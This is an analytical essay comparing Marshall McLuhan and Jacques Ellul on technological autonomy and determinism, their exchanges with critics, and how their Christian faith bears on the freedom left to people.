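# Marshall McLuhan and Jacques Ellul on whether technology escapes human control

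## The two writers and the two questions they raise

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian literary scholar who became the best-known media theorist of the 1960s. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French legal historian, sociologist and lay theologian. They worked separately, in different languages and with different training, but both came to believe that technology changes people and societies in ways its users neither choose nor notice. Readers have often taken both to mean that technology is out of control. That phrase combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about what it does to society, and a comparison of the two men has to treat these claims separately.

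### Lives and books

Ellul spent almost all his life in Bordeaux, where he grew up as the only child of a poor family. He read Marx's *Capital* in 1930 as a law student and found in it an explanation for why his father was so often out of work. He never joined the Marxists, but according to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, he still looked, as Marx had, for the force that most shapes an age, and concluded that in the twentieth century it was no longer capital. After a doctorate in the history of law, he taught at several universities until the Vichy government dismissed him in 1940. He then farmed and worked with the Resistance. From 1944 until he retired in 1980, he taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He served less than a year on the city council and came away convinced that "society cannot be changed through political action".

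The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* puts Ellul's output at more than fifty books and about a thousand articles. Three of the books matter most here. *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. *Propaganda* (French 1962, English 1965) applies the analysis to the shaping of opinion, and *The Technological System* (French 1977, English 1980) restates the theory for a world with computers.

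McLuhan studied English at the University of Manitoba and at Cambridge, and taught it at the University of Toronto for most of his career. His first book, *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), analyzed advertisements. *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) traced the habits of mind that he thought printing had given Europe, and *Understanding Media* (1964) extended this approach to technology in general, from clothing to television. *The Medium Is the Massage* (1967), a short picture-book made with the designer Quentin Fiore, presented the same ideas to a mass public. His methods remained those of a literary critic. In *Understanding Media* he remarks that a fairly complete handbook on the subject could be made from selections from Shakespeare. He proceeds by quotation, analogy and pun, while Ellul proceeds by the history of institutions, which makes McLuhan's thesis harder to identify than Ellul's.

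English readers received *The Technological Society* and *Understanding Media* in the same year, although Ellul had written his book a decade earlier. The French edition had gone almost unnoticed. Aldous Huxley recommended the book to John Wilkinson, a colleague at the University of California, and the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a think tank in Santa Barbara, arranged for Wilkinson to translate it. The book has had more influence in the United States than anywhere else.

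### Technique and medium

Ellul's subject is *technique*, which the English title translated as "technology", causing lasting confusion. In a note to the English edition he defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, "in every field of human activity". By absolute efficiency he meant that people look for the one best means to an end and then drop the others. Machines are the purest example, since every part serves the result, but they are only one part of technique. *Technique and Control* lists the areas where Ellul saw technique spreading beyond the machine: the organisation of production and economic planning; the organisation of armies, courts, firms and governments; and what he called human technique, which is applied to the individual, as in advertising, teaching methods, medicine and propaganda.

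A filing procedure is therefore technique, and so is a training method for recruits, even if neither involves a machine. Ellul thought that most modern organisational methods came before the widespread use of machinery and mattered more. The New Atlantis gives the standardised school test as a later example. Once a school system has adopted it, teachers, officials and publishers all work to improve scores and stop asking what the schooling was for, whether people or machines mark the papers.

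The term's breadth is also the most common complaint against it. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that the notion was too broad at a conference on technology in Santa Barbara in March 1962, to which Ellul had sent a long essay. Critics have continued to ask whether so many different methods add up to one thing. Ellul insisted that they do, and he described technique as having a wholeness, meaning that a budget, a drill and a turbine share a common nature whatever their use. He also believed that technique develops by its own laws, and it is hard to see how it could if these methods are not one thing.

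McLuhan's term is *medium*, and it too covers far more than the everyday word. In *Understanding Media*, he calls a medium "any extension of ourselves". He thought each technology enlarges some faculty of body or mind, as the wheel extends the foot, clothing the skin, and electric circuits the nervous system. His slogan that the medium is the message relies on a special sense of "message", the "change of scale or pace or pattern" that a technology brings into human affairs. People already had movement and roads before the railway. The railway sped up and enlarged what they did, which created new kinds of city, work and leisure, whatever freight the trains carried. Electric light is a clearer example because it has no content. Surgeons operate by it and teams play baseball by it, but McLuhan considered both uses beside the point, because the change that mattered to him was that activity no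 longer had to stop at dusk.

McLuhan's concept of a medium and Ellul's concept of technique overlap wherever there is a machine. McLuhan even writes, in a sentence that could pass for Ellul's, of "the technique of fragmentation" as the essence of machine technology. But a medium is always some artefact or language that extends a faculty. Speech, print, money and the light bulb all qualify, as do the paper form and the filing cabinet, but a method of filing or of training recruits does not obviously qualify. For Ellul, the method is the main thing and the cabinet is an accessory. Commentators easily miss this distinction. Cherow-O'Leary (2026), in *The metaphysics of Marshall Mcluhan*, glosses technique as "expanding technology", which leaves out most of what Ellul was writing about.

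McLuhan and Ellul also differ, though this is less often noticed, on whether technology is one thing or many. For Ellul, each new device or procedure adds more of the same to a single growing complex, which he calls technique. For McLuhan, each medium has its own pattern of effects, and one medium may undo the effects of another. He says that the aeroplane tends to dissolve the kind of city that the railway made, and that automation reverses the splitting-up of work that came with the mechanical factory. A reader of McLuhan can therefore sensibly ask whether one technology is better for people than another. Ellul's theory leaves much less room for that question because it depends more on what techniques have in common than on how they differ.

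### Development and effect

The phrase "technology out of control" contains two claims. One is the autonomy of technology, the claim that technology develops by its own internal laws and not by human aims, morals or politics. The other is technological determinism, the claim that technology fixes the shape of society. Many writers call both determinism. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) do so in *Introductory essay*, written for their collection on the social shaping of technology, but they divide the doctrine into a theory of society and a theory of technology, and cite Ellul under the second. The economist Robert Heilbroner had made much the same division in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. He then asked separately what the mill does to society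 and whether technology has "laws of motion" that explain why one mill came after the other.

The mechanical clock shows that the two questions can have different answers, since someone can accept determinism and reject autonomy. Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, reprints a passage of *Understanding Media* on how the clock began in medieval monasteries, which needed a common timetable for their communal life. Uniform hours then spread until work, eating and sleeping followed the clock instead of the body, and even clothes changed once a year at the convenience of industry. Ellul tells nearly the same story in *The Technological Society*, and the historian Lewis Mumford had told it before either of them. Someone who accepts this story can say that the clock remade European society and still deny that clocks developed by any law of their own. Monks wanted a device for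 a religious purpose. If they had wanted something else, Europe might have had other devices, or had the clock much later.

Technology could develop autonomously without determining what kind of society results. The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that inventions become inevitable once their components exist: "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their main evidence was that different people so often invent the same thing independently. For example, Galileo designed a pendulum clock around 1641, and Christiaan Huygens arrived at his own in 1656. MacKenzie and Wajcman report the objection that such twin inventions look less alike on inspection, and these two clocks did use different mechanisms to keep the pendulum swinging. But even if Ogburn and Thomas were right and better clocks were bound to come, it would not follow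 that the clocks were bound to produce any particular society. The historian David Landes compared timekeeping in China and Europe and, according to the Wolf Humanities Center's *Revolution in Time Synopsis*, concluded that European power grew out of the cultural acceptance of accurate timepieces. Landes credits the clock with enormous consequences, but he makes them depend on whether a society is willing to live by it.

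MacKenzie and Wajcman make the same point with the stirrup. The historian Lynn White had traced feudalism to it, arguing that stirrups let a rider strike with full force without falling off, and that only a class of landed warriors could afford the horses, armour and training this kind of fighting required. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that this may be true of the Franks, but that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. They conclude that "hard" determinism, in which a device is the simple cause of a social order, is wrong, but they think there is a good deal of truth in a "soft" version, in which technology is one strong influence among several. They are much more critical of the idea that technology is autonomous. They grant that new devices grow mostly out of existing ones, but argue that engineers use existing technology as material and that it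 does not determine what they make. They also regard the belief in autonomy as harmful, because people who think technology changes of its own accord will consider only how to adapt to it.

The distinction matters in practice, whether or not one accepts their verdict. If technology is autonomous but does not determine society, people cannot stop new devices from arriving, but they can still decide how to live with them. If technology determines society but is not autonomous, they have to decide before they adopt a device, because afterwards it is too late. Only someone who accepts the strong form of both claims has reason to think control is impossible at every stage.

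Ellul is usually read as holding both that technology is autonomous and that it determines social change, and his wording encourages this reading. He asserts autonomy when he writes that technique is "a reality in itself" with its own special laws. Under the same heading he asserts determinism, calling technique the "prime mover" of social, political and economic change. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, count these as separate theses in his work, alongside a third about "technological bluff", his late term for the inflated promises people make about technology. In his statements about the railway and the electric light, McLuhan describes their effects and says little about why people built them.

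### Contact between them

Cherow-O'Leary states in passing that McLuhan and Ellul never met. She gives no source, but the contact visible in print fits her statement, since it is evidence of reading rather than conversation. The closest they came to meeting may have been through Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar who had written his master's thesis under McLuhan. Ellul sent an essay to the Santa Barbara conference but did not attend, and Ong was among those who responded to it there. Ong agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

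McLuhan certainly knew *Propaganda*. In a letter of August 1968 that Kuhns prints, McLuhan calls its approach "very satisfactory" because it treats propaganda as "the total culture in action" rather than as a particular message sent through a particular medium. He returned to the book in *From Cliché to Archetype* (1970), written with the poet Wilfred Watson. In a passage that Kuhns also collects, he says that Ellul's theme is "the action and coexistence of all media at once", and that this explains why propaganda is invisible to those who live in it.

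McLuhan did praise Ellul, but he restated Ellul's ideas in his own terms. Ellul formally defined propaganda as a set of methods that an organised group uses to make a mass of people act as it wishes. He also described a diffuse kind, sociological propaganda, in which a whole way of life persuades people without anyone having planned it. McLuhan's summary fits that part of the book well, but it leaves out the organised group and its methods, which are what make propaganda a branch of technique. Ellul also discussed McLuhan critically in print.

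Few articles are devoted to comparing McLuhan and Ellul, though each man has a large literature of his own. Scholars of media ecology, the study of media as environments that shape the people within them, claim both as founders. *Marshall McLuhan and Jacques Ellul in Dialog* (Forsberg and Bennett, 2020) is an eighteen-page article in a journal of communication and religion. Cherow-O'Leary's article is mainly about McLuhan and uses Ellul as a parallel, and other treatments compare the two with a third figure, such as the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Most of the comparison therefore has to come from the two men's own books.

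## Whether technology develops and rules by its own laws

Ellul believed that technique obeys its own laws and that society has to follow it. He defended both claims for more than twenty years, with qualifications that his critics often overlooked. McLuhan never stated a position in those terms. He described people as the servants of their own devices, but elsewhere he denied that any of this was inevitable.

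### How technique comes to direct itself

Ellul's argument begins with someone choosing among several methods of doing a task. Once a calculation shows that one method is the most efficient, he writes in *The Technological Society*, there is nothing left to choose, any more than a person can choose whether four is greater than three. He calls this the automatism of technical choice. In his view, a person still makes the decision, but anyone with the same figures would make the same one, and those who keep to an older method are bound to lose to those who adopt the more efficient one.

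Each new technique then creates problems that require more technique. Ellul's example is the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn, so inventors built spinning machines. These soon made more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed. In a modern case from Hanks and Hanks, power stations cause acid rain and engineers respond with scrubbers for the chimneys. Nobody has to plan such a sequence, because each inventor only deals with the problem the last invention created.

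A spinning mill also needs transport, credit and a disciplined workforce, so techniques in one field come to depend on techniques in others. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) argues that these connections had by then formed a system, in which each part has to suit the other parts before it suits any human need. (This English version also translates technique as "technology".) He says the system lacks feedback, by which he means correction at the source. When something goes wrong, people add a remedy for the effects and leave the cause alone. He mentions housing built to the most economical technical standards. Everyone could see that it was socially and psychologically disastrous, he says, yet builders had been putting up the same kind for twenty years because changing it would have meant reopening an enormous set of interrelated decisions.

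In the last step, morals and politics adapt to the system. Ellul grants that governments make decisions about technology all the time, but says that technicians prepare those decisions. He adds that a state is an organisation of power and will choose only what increases its power. In 1968 Peru asked the Soviet Union for help with a copper deposit that was very hard to mine. The Soviet experts reported that only the United States had the technology, and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans. Hanks and Hanks add the example of the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law that capped what the operator of a nuclear plant had to pay after an accident. Full insurance would have cost too much, so Congress changed the liability rules to fit the reactors.

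Ellul concludes that technology "maps its own route", but he objected when some readers took this to mean that nothing can affect it. He compares technology to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes but is still very different from a colony. A government can halt a technical development, and a poor economy can deprive it of money. But in his view, neither can set its direction, and a government that defies a technical imperative will eventually ruin itself.

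That last claim is difficult to test, because Ellul does not say how long the ruin may take. One of his examples also counts against him. He cites Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, as proof that people must finish a project once they have launched it, even when they know it is disastrous. But the US Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and neither American politics nor American aviation collapsed. Britain and France kept Concorde going largely because of a treaty and national prestige, which are political reasons.

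### Whether something outside technique drives it

The economist Robert Theobald thought that Ellul had described a real phenomenon but mistaken its cause. Theobald reviewed *The Technological Society* for *The Nation* in October 1964, and the magazine printed an exchange between them the following May (Ellul and Theobald (1965), *The Biology of Technique*). Theobald had attributed the pattern of technical progress to military and economic rivalry among nations, and to the race between production and demand. Ellul replied that such factors give technical society only its "secondary characteristics". He argued that better international relations or a different economic structure would change practically nothing, because technique evolves "apart from man's intentions". He quoted the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who wrote that techniques behave over time like living species.

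Theobald accepted much of this, agreeing that technique had largely become independent and had replaced nature as the human environment. But he named three constraints on every government: it has to keep demand in balance with supply, earn enough from exports to pay for imports, and try to deter attackers. He argued that as long as these constraints remain, no country can control technique for people's benefit, and hardly any can even see its long-run effects. He also thought that the same technology was compatible with many kinds of economy and society, and that people would determine which kind they got, by choice or by default.

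Japan's suppression of guns, which Hanks and Hanks cite in Ellul's favour, supports Theobald at least as well. Japan's rulers saw guns as a threat to the samurai order and suppressed them while the country was isolated. In the nineteenth century, when foreign powers became a danger, Japan went back to making them. Hanks and Hanks see this as a local retreat within a general tendency to advance. But Theobald would also predict that guns would disappear while Japan had no foreign rivals to fear and return once it did. Even the automatism of technical choice seems to depend on competition, since people without rivals can keep a less efficient method for as long as they like. Ellul could reply that states now compete by technical means, so their rivalry is part of the system. But the "intrinsic" laws of technique would then include war and trade, which makes the claim that technology follows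 its own laws much weaker than it sounds.

Ellul had a better answer to those who blamed capitalism. The Marxist writer Benjamin Coriat argued in 1976 that capital adopts only the techniques that raise profits or increase its control over workers. Ellul replied that technology had the same structure and effects in the Soviet Union, where there were no capitalists. This is a fair point against Coriat, but it does not answer Theobald, because the Soviet Union was in the arms race too.

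The American historian Leo Marx raised a more basic objection in a 2010 essay in the journal *Technology and Culture*. He argued that "technology" is an abstraction that people wrongly treat as an agent. The word came into general use because older terms such as "machinery" and "the mechanical arts" no longer covered things as large as a railway system, which includes companies, laws and trained staff as well as engines. Having one word for all this makes it easy to speak as if a single thing were acting. Marx thought that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen", and that talk of where technology is taking us hides the economic and political relations among the people who decide and relieves citizens of the work of deciding.

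When Theobald said that man could take control of technique, Ellul asked whether "man" meant the intellectuals, the technicians or the politicians. When writers proposed that the state should direct technology, he asked who would staff this marvellous state. One can fairly ask Ellul who carries out technique. He partly answers this by saying that the system has no intentions and that technicians embody it. But if the system works only through what technicians and officials do, then to call it autonomous is to claim that people in such positions nearly always put efficiency first. That may well be true, but their behaviour also changes with how an institution trains, pays and supervises its staff, so the claim gives less support to the idea that technology follows its own laws.

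### How users come to serve their devices

McLuhan also read Theobald. In the introduction to *Understanding Media*, he quotes Theobald's remark that a better understanding of how depressions develop had helped to control them, and says that understanding media likewise helps to control them. McLuhan attributes people's limited control to what they fail to perceive, whereas Ellul attributes it to efficiency.

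In *Three Species of Technological Dependency*, the Canadian philosopher Jim Gerrie (2008) reconstructs McLuhan's idea of numbness as an argument about attention. People do not usually attend to a faculty while they are using it. Someone who reaches for a cup thinks about the cup and not the hand. If every technology extends a faculty, people will overlook their technologies in the same way, especially the most familiar ones. McLuhan himself prefers medical and mythical language. He writes that electric technology exposes the central nervous system, which "we have to numb" to survive, and he compares the user to Narcissus, who did not recognise his own reflection in the water. Gerrie suggests that the medical imagery may be just a literary man's way of describing inattention. If he is right, the argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on claims about physiology.

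After discussing numbness, McLuhan argues that people serve their technologies. He writes that by continuously embracing technologies, "we relate to them as servomechanisms". A servomechanism is a component that responds to signals to keep a machine on course, such as the motor that holds a ship's rudder. One of McLuhan's examples is an executive who bought a clock as an aid but now eats, meets and leaves on its signal. In the same chapter, he compares people to bees because they enable machines to multiply and take on new forms, much as bees fertilise plants. In return, machines provide people with wealth.

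This is close to Ellul's picture of a technique that grows by its own momentum, and McLuhan has a rough theory of invention to support it. He writes that "group pressures and irritations" prompt people to invent things as counter-irritants. Gerrie adds that if people habitually respond to irritation by inventing, and their inventions produce new irritations, then inventing leads to more inventing. In McLuhan's account, this process continues because people do not see it. He does not say that the most efficient method always wins, and his account does not require a system in which every technique depends on the rest.

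He could therefore say that seeing it would make a difference. *The Medium Is the Massage* says that there is "absolutely no inevitability", provided that people are willing to contemplate what is happening. McLuhan may not have written that sentence himself, since Kuhns lists it as a quotation from the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, though in the book's running text it follows McLuhan's own sentences without Whitehead's name. He held the idea in any case. In a letter to *Life* magazine, McLuhan (1966) says that the effects of new technology on literature are "only inevitable to the extent that they are unforeseen", and attributes determinism to people who are determined to ignore what is going on around them. *The Global Village*, published in 1989, after his death, repeats that nothing is inevitable where people are willing to pay attention.

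Robert Logan, in *McLuhan Misunderstood*, calls this soft determinism, meaning that technology is one of many factors in human behaviour. *McLuhan as Liberator of the Technologically Determined*, an online essay that quotes Logan, calls the label a truism, since everyone agrees that some things happen to people against their plans. The label also leaves out the distinctive claim in McLuhan's letter, that the force of technology depends on how much people notice its effects. Ellul's housing example is evidence against this bolder claim, because the building continued even though people had noticed what the housing did to its residents. Awareness may be necessary for control, but McLuhan often writes as if it were nearly sufficient.

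### Television in both accounts

McLuhan thought that television involves its viewers far more deeply than print does, because they have to complete the image and cannot keep it in the background. His best example was President Kennedy's funeral in 1963, when a whole population took part in one ritual. He also described the child who leaves a home full of adult news about war and inflation for a classroom where information is scarce and organised by subject and timetable. He believed this conflict would exist whatever the programmes were. He thought critics who wanted better programmes were judging television as a poor kind of print, and he compared complaining to a broadcaster with complaining to the hot-dog seller about how the team is playing.

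Someone following Ellul's argument would look at what surrounds the television set. A broadcaster that depends on advertising has to show advertisers how many people are watching, so it needs methods for measuring audiences. It then uses the measurements to choose programmes. Political parties hire people who know how to use television, because a party that didn't would lose votes to those that did. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, and together they change how people campaign and sell. A family that gets rid of its television still lives under governments that used television to win office.

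South Africa comes close to a test of whether technology develops by its own laws. Its government kept television out for years on political and moral grounds, and a national service began only in 1976, about a generation after television had spread in Britain and the United States. So long a delay is evidence against such laws, though Ellul would say that politics still lost, as it always does. The case is awkward for McLuhan too. The ministers who kept television out believed that it would change their society, so they had done some of the contemplating he asked for, but they only delayed its arrival.

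### What Ellul's criticism of McLuhan hits

In the introduction to *The Technological System*, Ellul reviews the names others have given modern society. He takes McLuhan (spelled "MacLuhan" in the English edition) to be saying that the new mass media are the decisive fact of that society. His main objections are that technological progress produces the media, not the reverse, and that McLuhan exaggerates by making them "the sole explanation for everything happening in our society". Ellul calls McLuhan's theses seductive and his "intellectual acrobatics" admirable, but says that they refer to no verifiable reality.

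The objection that technology produces media assumes that "media" means press, radio and television. McLuhan also counted the wheel and the electric light as media, and under that definition Ellul's sentence means only that technology produces technology, which McLuhan had no reason to deny. The objection still has some force, because television as people knew it depended on methods such as audience research, advertising campaigns and broadcasting rules as well as on cameras and sets. McLuhan's term covers these methods badly if at all. A theory of media can explain the effects of television in the home better than it can explain why nearly every home has a set.

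McLuhan's wide definition of a medium doesn't answer the complaint that he relies on a sole explanation, and it may make the problem worse. He attributes the French Revolution to print, which he says had made the French uniform from north to south. England had no such revolution, he says, because the oral tradition of the common law, backed by Parliament, kept print from taking full hold. Since McLuhan also counts speech as a medium, he can describe the whole episode as one medium resisting another, even though it seems to show that institutions can block a technology. If almost anything people make or say can be a medium, it is hard to find a rival cause that would count against him.

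Ellul is open to the same complaint. In that introduction he reviews several accounts of modern society, including Raymond Aron's "industrial society", the "consumer society" and the "society of spectacle" of the situationists, a group of radical French artists and writers. Each time he replies that the feature described depends on technology. He can always give this reply because he defines technique to include advertising and administration as well as machines. Both men use a concept so wide that it absorbs the alternatives, but Ellul noticed this problem only in McLuhan.

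### Habit or cult

Gerrie proposes replacing the language of autonomy and determinism, which he thinks has put social scientists off the subject, with that of technological dependency. He uses this term for any theory that something in technological practice itself systematically hinders people from judging the practice ethically. He calls such a theory determinism if the hindrance is strong enough to prevent any meaningful judgement, and dependency only if it leaves people some room to act against the tendency. His distinction differs from the usual one because it concerns what people are able to question, not what shape society takes. He classes Ellul and McLuhan as dependency theorists, together with Herbert Marcuse, who thought that industrial society wins people's compliance by making them comfortable.

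Gerrie argues that, for Ellul, the hindrance resembles membership of a cult. Technical civilisation gives people a common project, as religions do, and makes it seem wrong to stand aside. It also inspires awe, because most people do not understand the techniques around them and are like "prehistoric man in the midst of nature". Ellul defined the sacred as what people unconsciously decide to respect, and Gerrie stresses that they do so unconsciously. Unlike a public religion, reverence for technique has no scriptures and does not have to defend doctrines against rivals, so critics have little to attack, and people are scandalised to hear that technique causes evil.

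In Gerrie's account, McLuhan likens technology to a habit that can become an addiction. All technologies involve routine, from pounding grain in a village to managing air traffic, and people stop noticing what they do routinely. Much of the difficulty in giving up a bad habit is catching oneself doing it. On this model, technology can escape human control even if people don't revere it and nobody benefits.

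Gerrie finds all three models useful but prefers McLuhan's. Marcuse holds the industrial elite particularly responsible, and Ellul the scientific "high priests". Gerrie thinks this is hard to reconcile with their claim that dependency reaches everyone, and that it encourages people to vilify the elite instead of examining their own practice. A habit belongs to particular people and particular devices, so people who do not share it can see its effects. He therefore recommends that as many of the people affected as possible take part in decisions about a technology, much as recovering addicts help one another.

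The other half of Ellul's case, that techniques are linked and the technical system lacks feedback, does not depend on awe of technique. Even if people lost all respect for technique, the next housing estate would still have to match the existing drains, budgets and building firms. Wide participation would do more to change people's habits than to loosen these constraints.

Gerrie's claim that outsiders can see what users miss fits the early years of television, when households without a set could compare their evenings with their neighbours'. It is harder to apply to writing, because nearly every adult in a literate country reads, and McLuhan thought that children learn the alphabet too young to notice its effects on them. The few adults who cannot read might notice effects that readers miss, but they are the least likely to take part in public consultations, which rely on letters, forms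 and published drafts. We know the most famous warning about writing, Socrates' claim that it will make people forgetful, because Plato wrote it down in the *Phaedrus*.

Gerrie also suggests that people who depend on different technologies should compare their dependencies, which works somewhat better. Someone who grew up reading Chinese may notice things about the alphabet that an English reader does not, and an English reader may notice things about Chinese characters. But neither can report what it is like to live without writing. Outsiders are most useful while a technology is still spreading, and they become scarce as everyone comes to depend on it.

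## Christian faith and the freedom left to people

Ellul believed Christian faith let people see technology from outside, even when everyone around them depended on it. McLuhan was a Christian too, but he mostly kept his religion out of his books on media and looked to artists for that outside view.

### Two conversions

McLuhan was brought up a Baptist and described himself as agnostic when he was a student in Manitoba. At Cambridge he read G. K. Chesterton, the English essayist and Catholic convert. In a 1935 letter that Cherow-O'Leary quotes, he says that Chesterton had not convinced him of religious faith but had "prevented my despair from becoming a habit". He also read Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who was reviving the thought of Thomas Aquinas. According to Farrell's *Contextualizing Marshall McLuhan*, McLuhan found Maritain's *Art and Scholasticism* on a Cambridge reading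 list in 1934 and later told Maritain that it had been "a revelation". He became a Catholic in 1937 and spent most of his career at two Catholic colleges, one in St. Louis and one within the University of Toronto.

McLuhan took from the tradition of Aquinas above all the habit of thinking by analogy, of looking for likeness between things that remain different. The theologian Donald Gelpi says that the Catholic imagination tends toward "both-and" and the American Protestant imagination toward "either-or". Farrell draws on this contrast to suggest that McLuhan converted partly because he preferred the Catholic way of thinking. This is a guess, but McLuhan did connect analogy with media. He told Maritain that literacy destroys the awareness of analogy because "the literate man insists on visual connections". If he was right, print had damaged a way of thinking that he valued as a Catholic,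 so he had a religious reason to care what came after it. However, he denied that he would base any theology on his understanding of technology.

Ellul had no religious upbringing. His father was a sceptic in the manner of Voltaire, and his mother, a devout Protestant, kept her faith private at her husband's wish. Ellul found in Marx an explanation of his family's poverty, but nothing about life, death or love. *Jacques Ellul's Conversions and Protestant Theology* (Christians, 2006) dates his conversion to Christianity, which he called "very brutal and sudden", to four years after his conversion to Marx. According to Cherow-O'Leary, he was working alone in a house when he felt an overwhelming presence, though he saw and heard nothing, and he fled. He eventually concluded that it had been God. He later sat on the national council of the French Reformed Church.

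Ellul's theology drew on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard and the Swiss Reformed theologian Karl Barth. *Christians* stresses two of Barth's themes, that God is wholly other than the world and that God is perfectly free. Ellul reasoned that if no earthly necessity binds God, God can give people a freedom that no earthly system can give or take away.

### Necessity and freedom in Ellul

Ellul wrote sociological books about necessity and theological books about freedom. He meant people to read them against each other, and did not try to merge Marx with Barth. The New Atlantis quotes his 1970 explanation that a biblical or theological analysis "answered" each sociological one, in the sense that it supplied the opposite pole rather than a refutation. He called this method dialectic. Gelpi's "either-or" describes it badly, since Ellul kept both sides of the contradiction.

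Ellul wrote *The Meaning of the City* and *The Ethics of Freedom* as Christian counterparts to *The Technological Society*. Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul* described *The Ethics of Freedom* as his largest and most important Christian "answer" to the state of the world. In 1981 Ellul complained that nobody was reading his studies together. He was partly to blame, because he did not mention in *The Technological Society* that it had a counterpart.

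Someone who reads only that half will find very little hope. In the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) writes of the technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He also dismisses the philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic writer Emmanuel Mounier, who hoped people would regain control of their technical means through an additional quantity of "soul". Ellul therefore did not mean his own faith as a spiritual supplement to technique.

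In the essay "On Dialectic" (1981), Ellul argued that human life has meaning only if people can still change something, and that change requires something to oppose the existing state of affairs. If a system takes in every human activity, none of those activities can oppose it. The opposition has to come from outside the system, and Ellul thought that only a transcendent God is outside it.

The New Atlantis raises the objection that the total system Ellul describes may be a product of his method, since people seem to act freely when they make art, play sport or go walking in the hills. The magazine replies that these activities offer less and less resistance as technique absorbs more of life. But Ellul's argument requires that technique leave nothing outside it, so showing that it leaves less and less does not fully answer the objection.

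Elsewhere Ellul is more cautious. In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he describes his forecast as an extrapolation that "never represents more than a probability". He expects events to follow this course unless people rouse themselves to act or something decisive and unforeseeable happens. In remarks published by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, he again says that his descriptions hold as long as people remain passive, and that a few possibilities of intervention still exist. He compares his method to that of Marx, who described the workers' situation as hopeless because he expected that, once they saw it that way, they would look for a way out and find one. Ellul adds that this is "not a question of metaphysical fatalism".

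These statements are hard to reconcile with "On Dialectic". The foreword suggests that anyone who wakes up can change the course of events, while the essay suggests that only faith offers an escape. "Christians" reconciles the two by treating God's freedom as the source of human freedom, so people act and God makes them able to. An unbeliever can accept Ellul's warning and act on it, but Ellul gives unbelievers little reason to expect success.

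### The spoken word and the image

Ellul (1985) combines his sociology and theology in *The Humiliation of the Word*, a book about speech. He distinguishes reality, which people can see and measure, from truth, which concerns the purpose of a life and the meaning of justice and love. He argues that images can convey only reality. One of his examples is a magazine cover of Pope Pius XII at prayer. The photograph recorded the Pope's posture, but it would have looked the same if he had only been posing.

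Ellul also thought that viewers take in an image all at once and are convinced before they have had time to criticise it. Speech, in his view, takes time and is always somewhat ambiguous, so listeners have to work out what the speaker means and can question or ignore it. This is why it mattered to him that the God of the Bible speaks and remains unseen. He even considered the uncertainty of language a blessing, because people who could express truth perfectly would have nothing left to say and would be like specimens in "a butterfly museum".

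Ellul's association of truth with the spoken word comes partly from Kierkegaard, who accused philosophers since Plato of treating knowledge as a kind of seeing and preferred Socrates, who looked for truth in conversation. Ellul added the connection between seeing and technique. He says that technicians need diagrams because words are too imprecise for them, and that economics became a technique once economists could reduce it to tables showing what each industry buys from the others. Gozzi, a communication scholar, describes the spoken word as the realm of truth that Ellul set against technique.

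McLuhan also thought that modern Europe had overvalued the eye, but Ellul said he was "utterly at odds" with McLuhan's account of the senses. McLuhan held that the eye presents the world as continuous and sequential, while the ear takes in everything at once from all sides. Ellul replied that this is true of sight only if we are thinking of alphabetic writing, and of hearing only if we are thinking of music. People recognise a face faster than a voice, and they hear a sentence word by word. This is a good objection to a general theory of the senses, but it is weaker against McLuhan's historical claim that reading trained Europeans to think linearly. Ellul himself says that writing makes people think of discourse as linear.

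McLuhan and Ellul disagreed most sharply about television. Stevenson and Garland (2018), in *The Reality of the Counterculture*, quote McLuhan calling television "not a pictorial medium but an audial-tactile one". He grouped television with media of the ear and expected it to bring back the shared involvement of societies without writing. Ellul grouped it with images. He recalled that during the May 1968 disturbances in France, people listened to transistor radios while they built barricades and used the news from other districts to plan their tactics. He could not imagine them doing this in front of a television set, because television demands the viewer's whole attention.

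McLuhan and Ellul disagree partly because they meant different things by participation. McLuhan thought viewers participate when their senses complete the image on the screen, while Ellul thought people participate in a conversation when they can answer and be answered. The audience for Kennedy's funeral was deeply involved in McLuhan's sense, but no one watching could reply. Ellul's sense is more relevant to freedom, since people can be absorbed in an event without having any say in it. But his radio example does not fit his theory very well. Listeners could not answer the radio either, and it helped them mainly because it left their hands free.

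A propagandist can use speech as well as images. Ellul answered that speech becomes a falsehood when it serves only to produce results. This is reasonable, but it makes freedom depend on how people use speech, and no longer on the difference between speech and images.

On another point, Ellul was closer to McLuhan than he admitted. Forsberg and Bennett credit McLuhan with helping to turn communication scholars' attention from the content of messages to their effects. Ellul also put effects ahead of content when he wrote that it makes no difference whether a comic strip's content is revolutionary, because the image itself encourages conformity. He agreed with McLuhan that television was leading people back to a world of myth, though he gave different reasons and doubted that any good would come of it.

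### Optimist and pessimist

Readers commonly treat McLuhan as the optimist and Ellul as the pessimist. The essay *Technological Pessimism* stresses the dialectical character of Ellul's thought, but still summarises his view as the claim that technology has produced a "gulag". The Center for Christogenesis calls McLuhan prophetic and links him with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed that human minds were growing together into a single consciousness.

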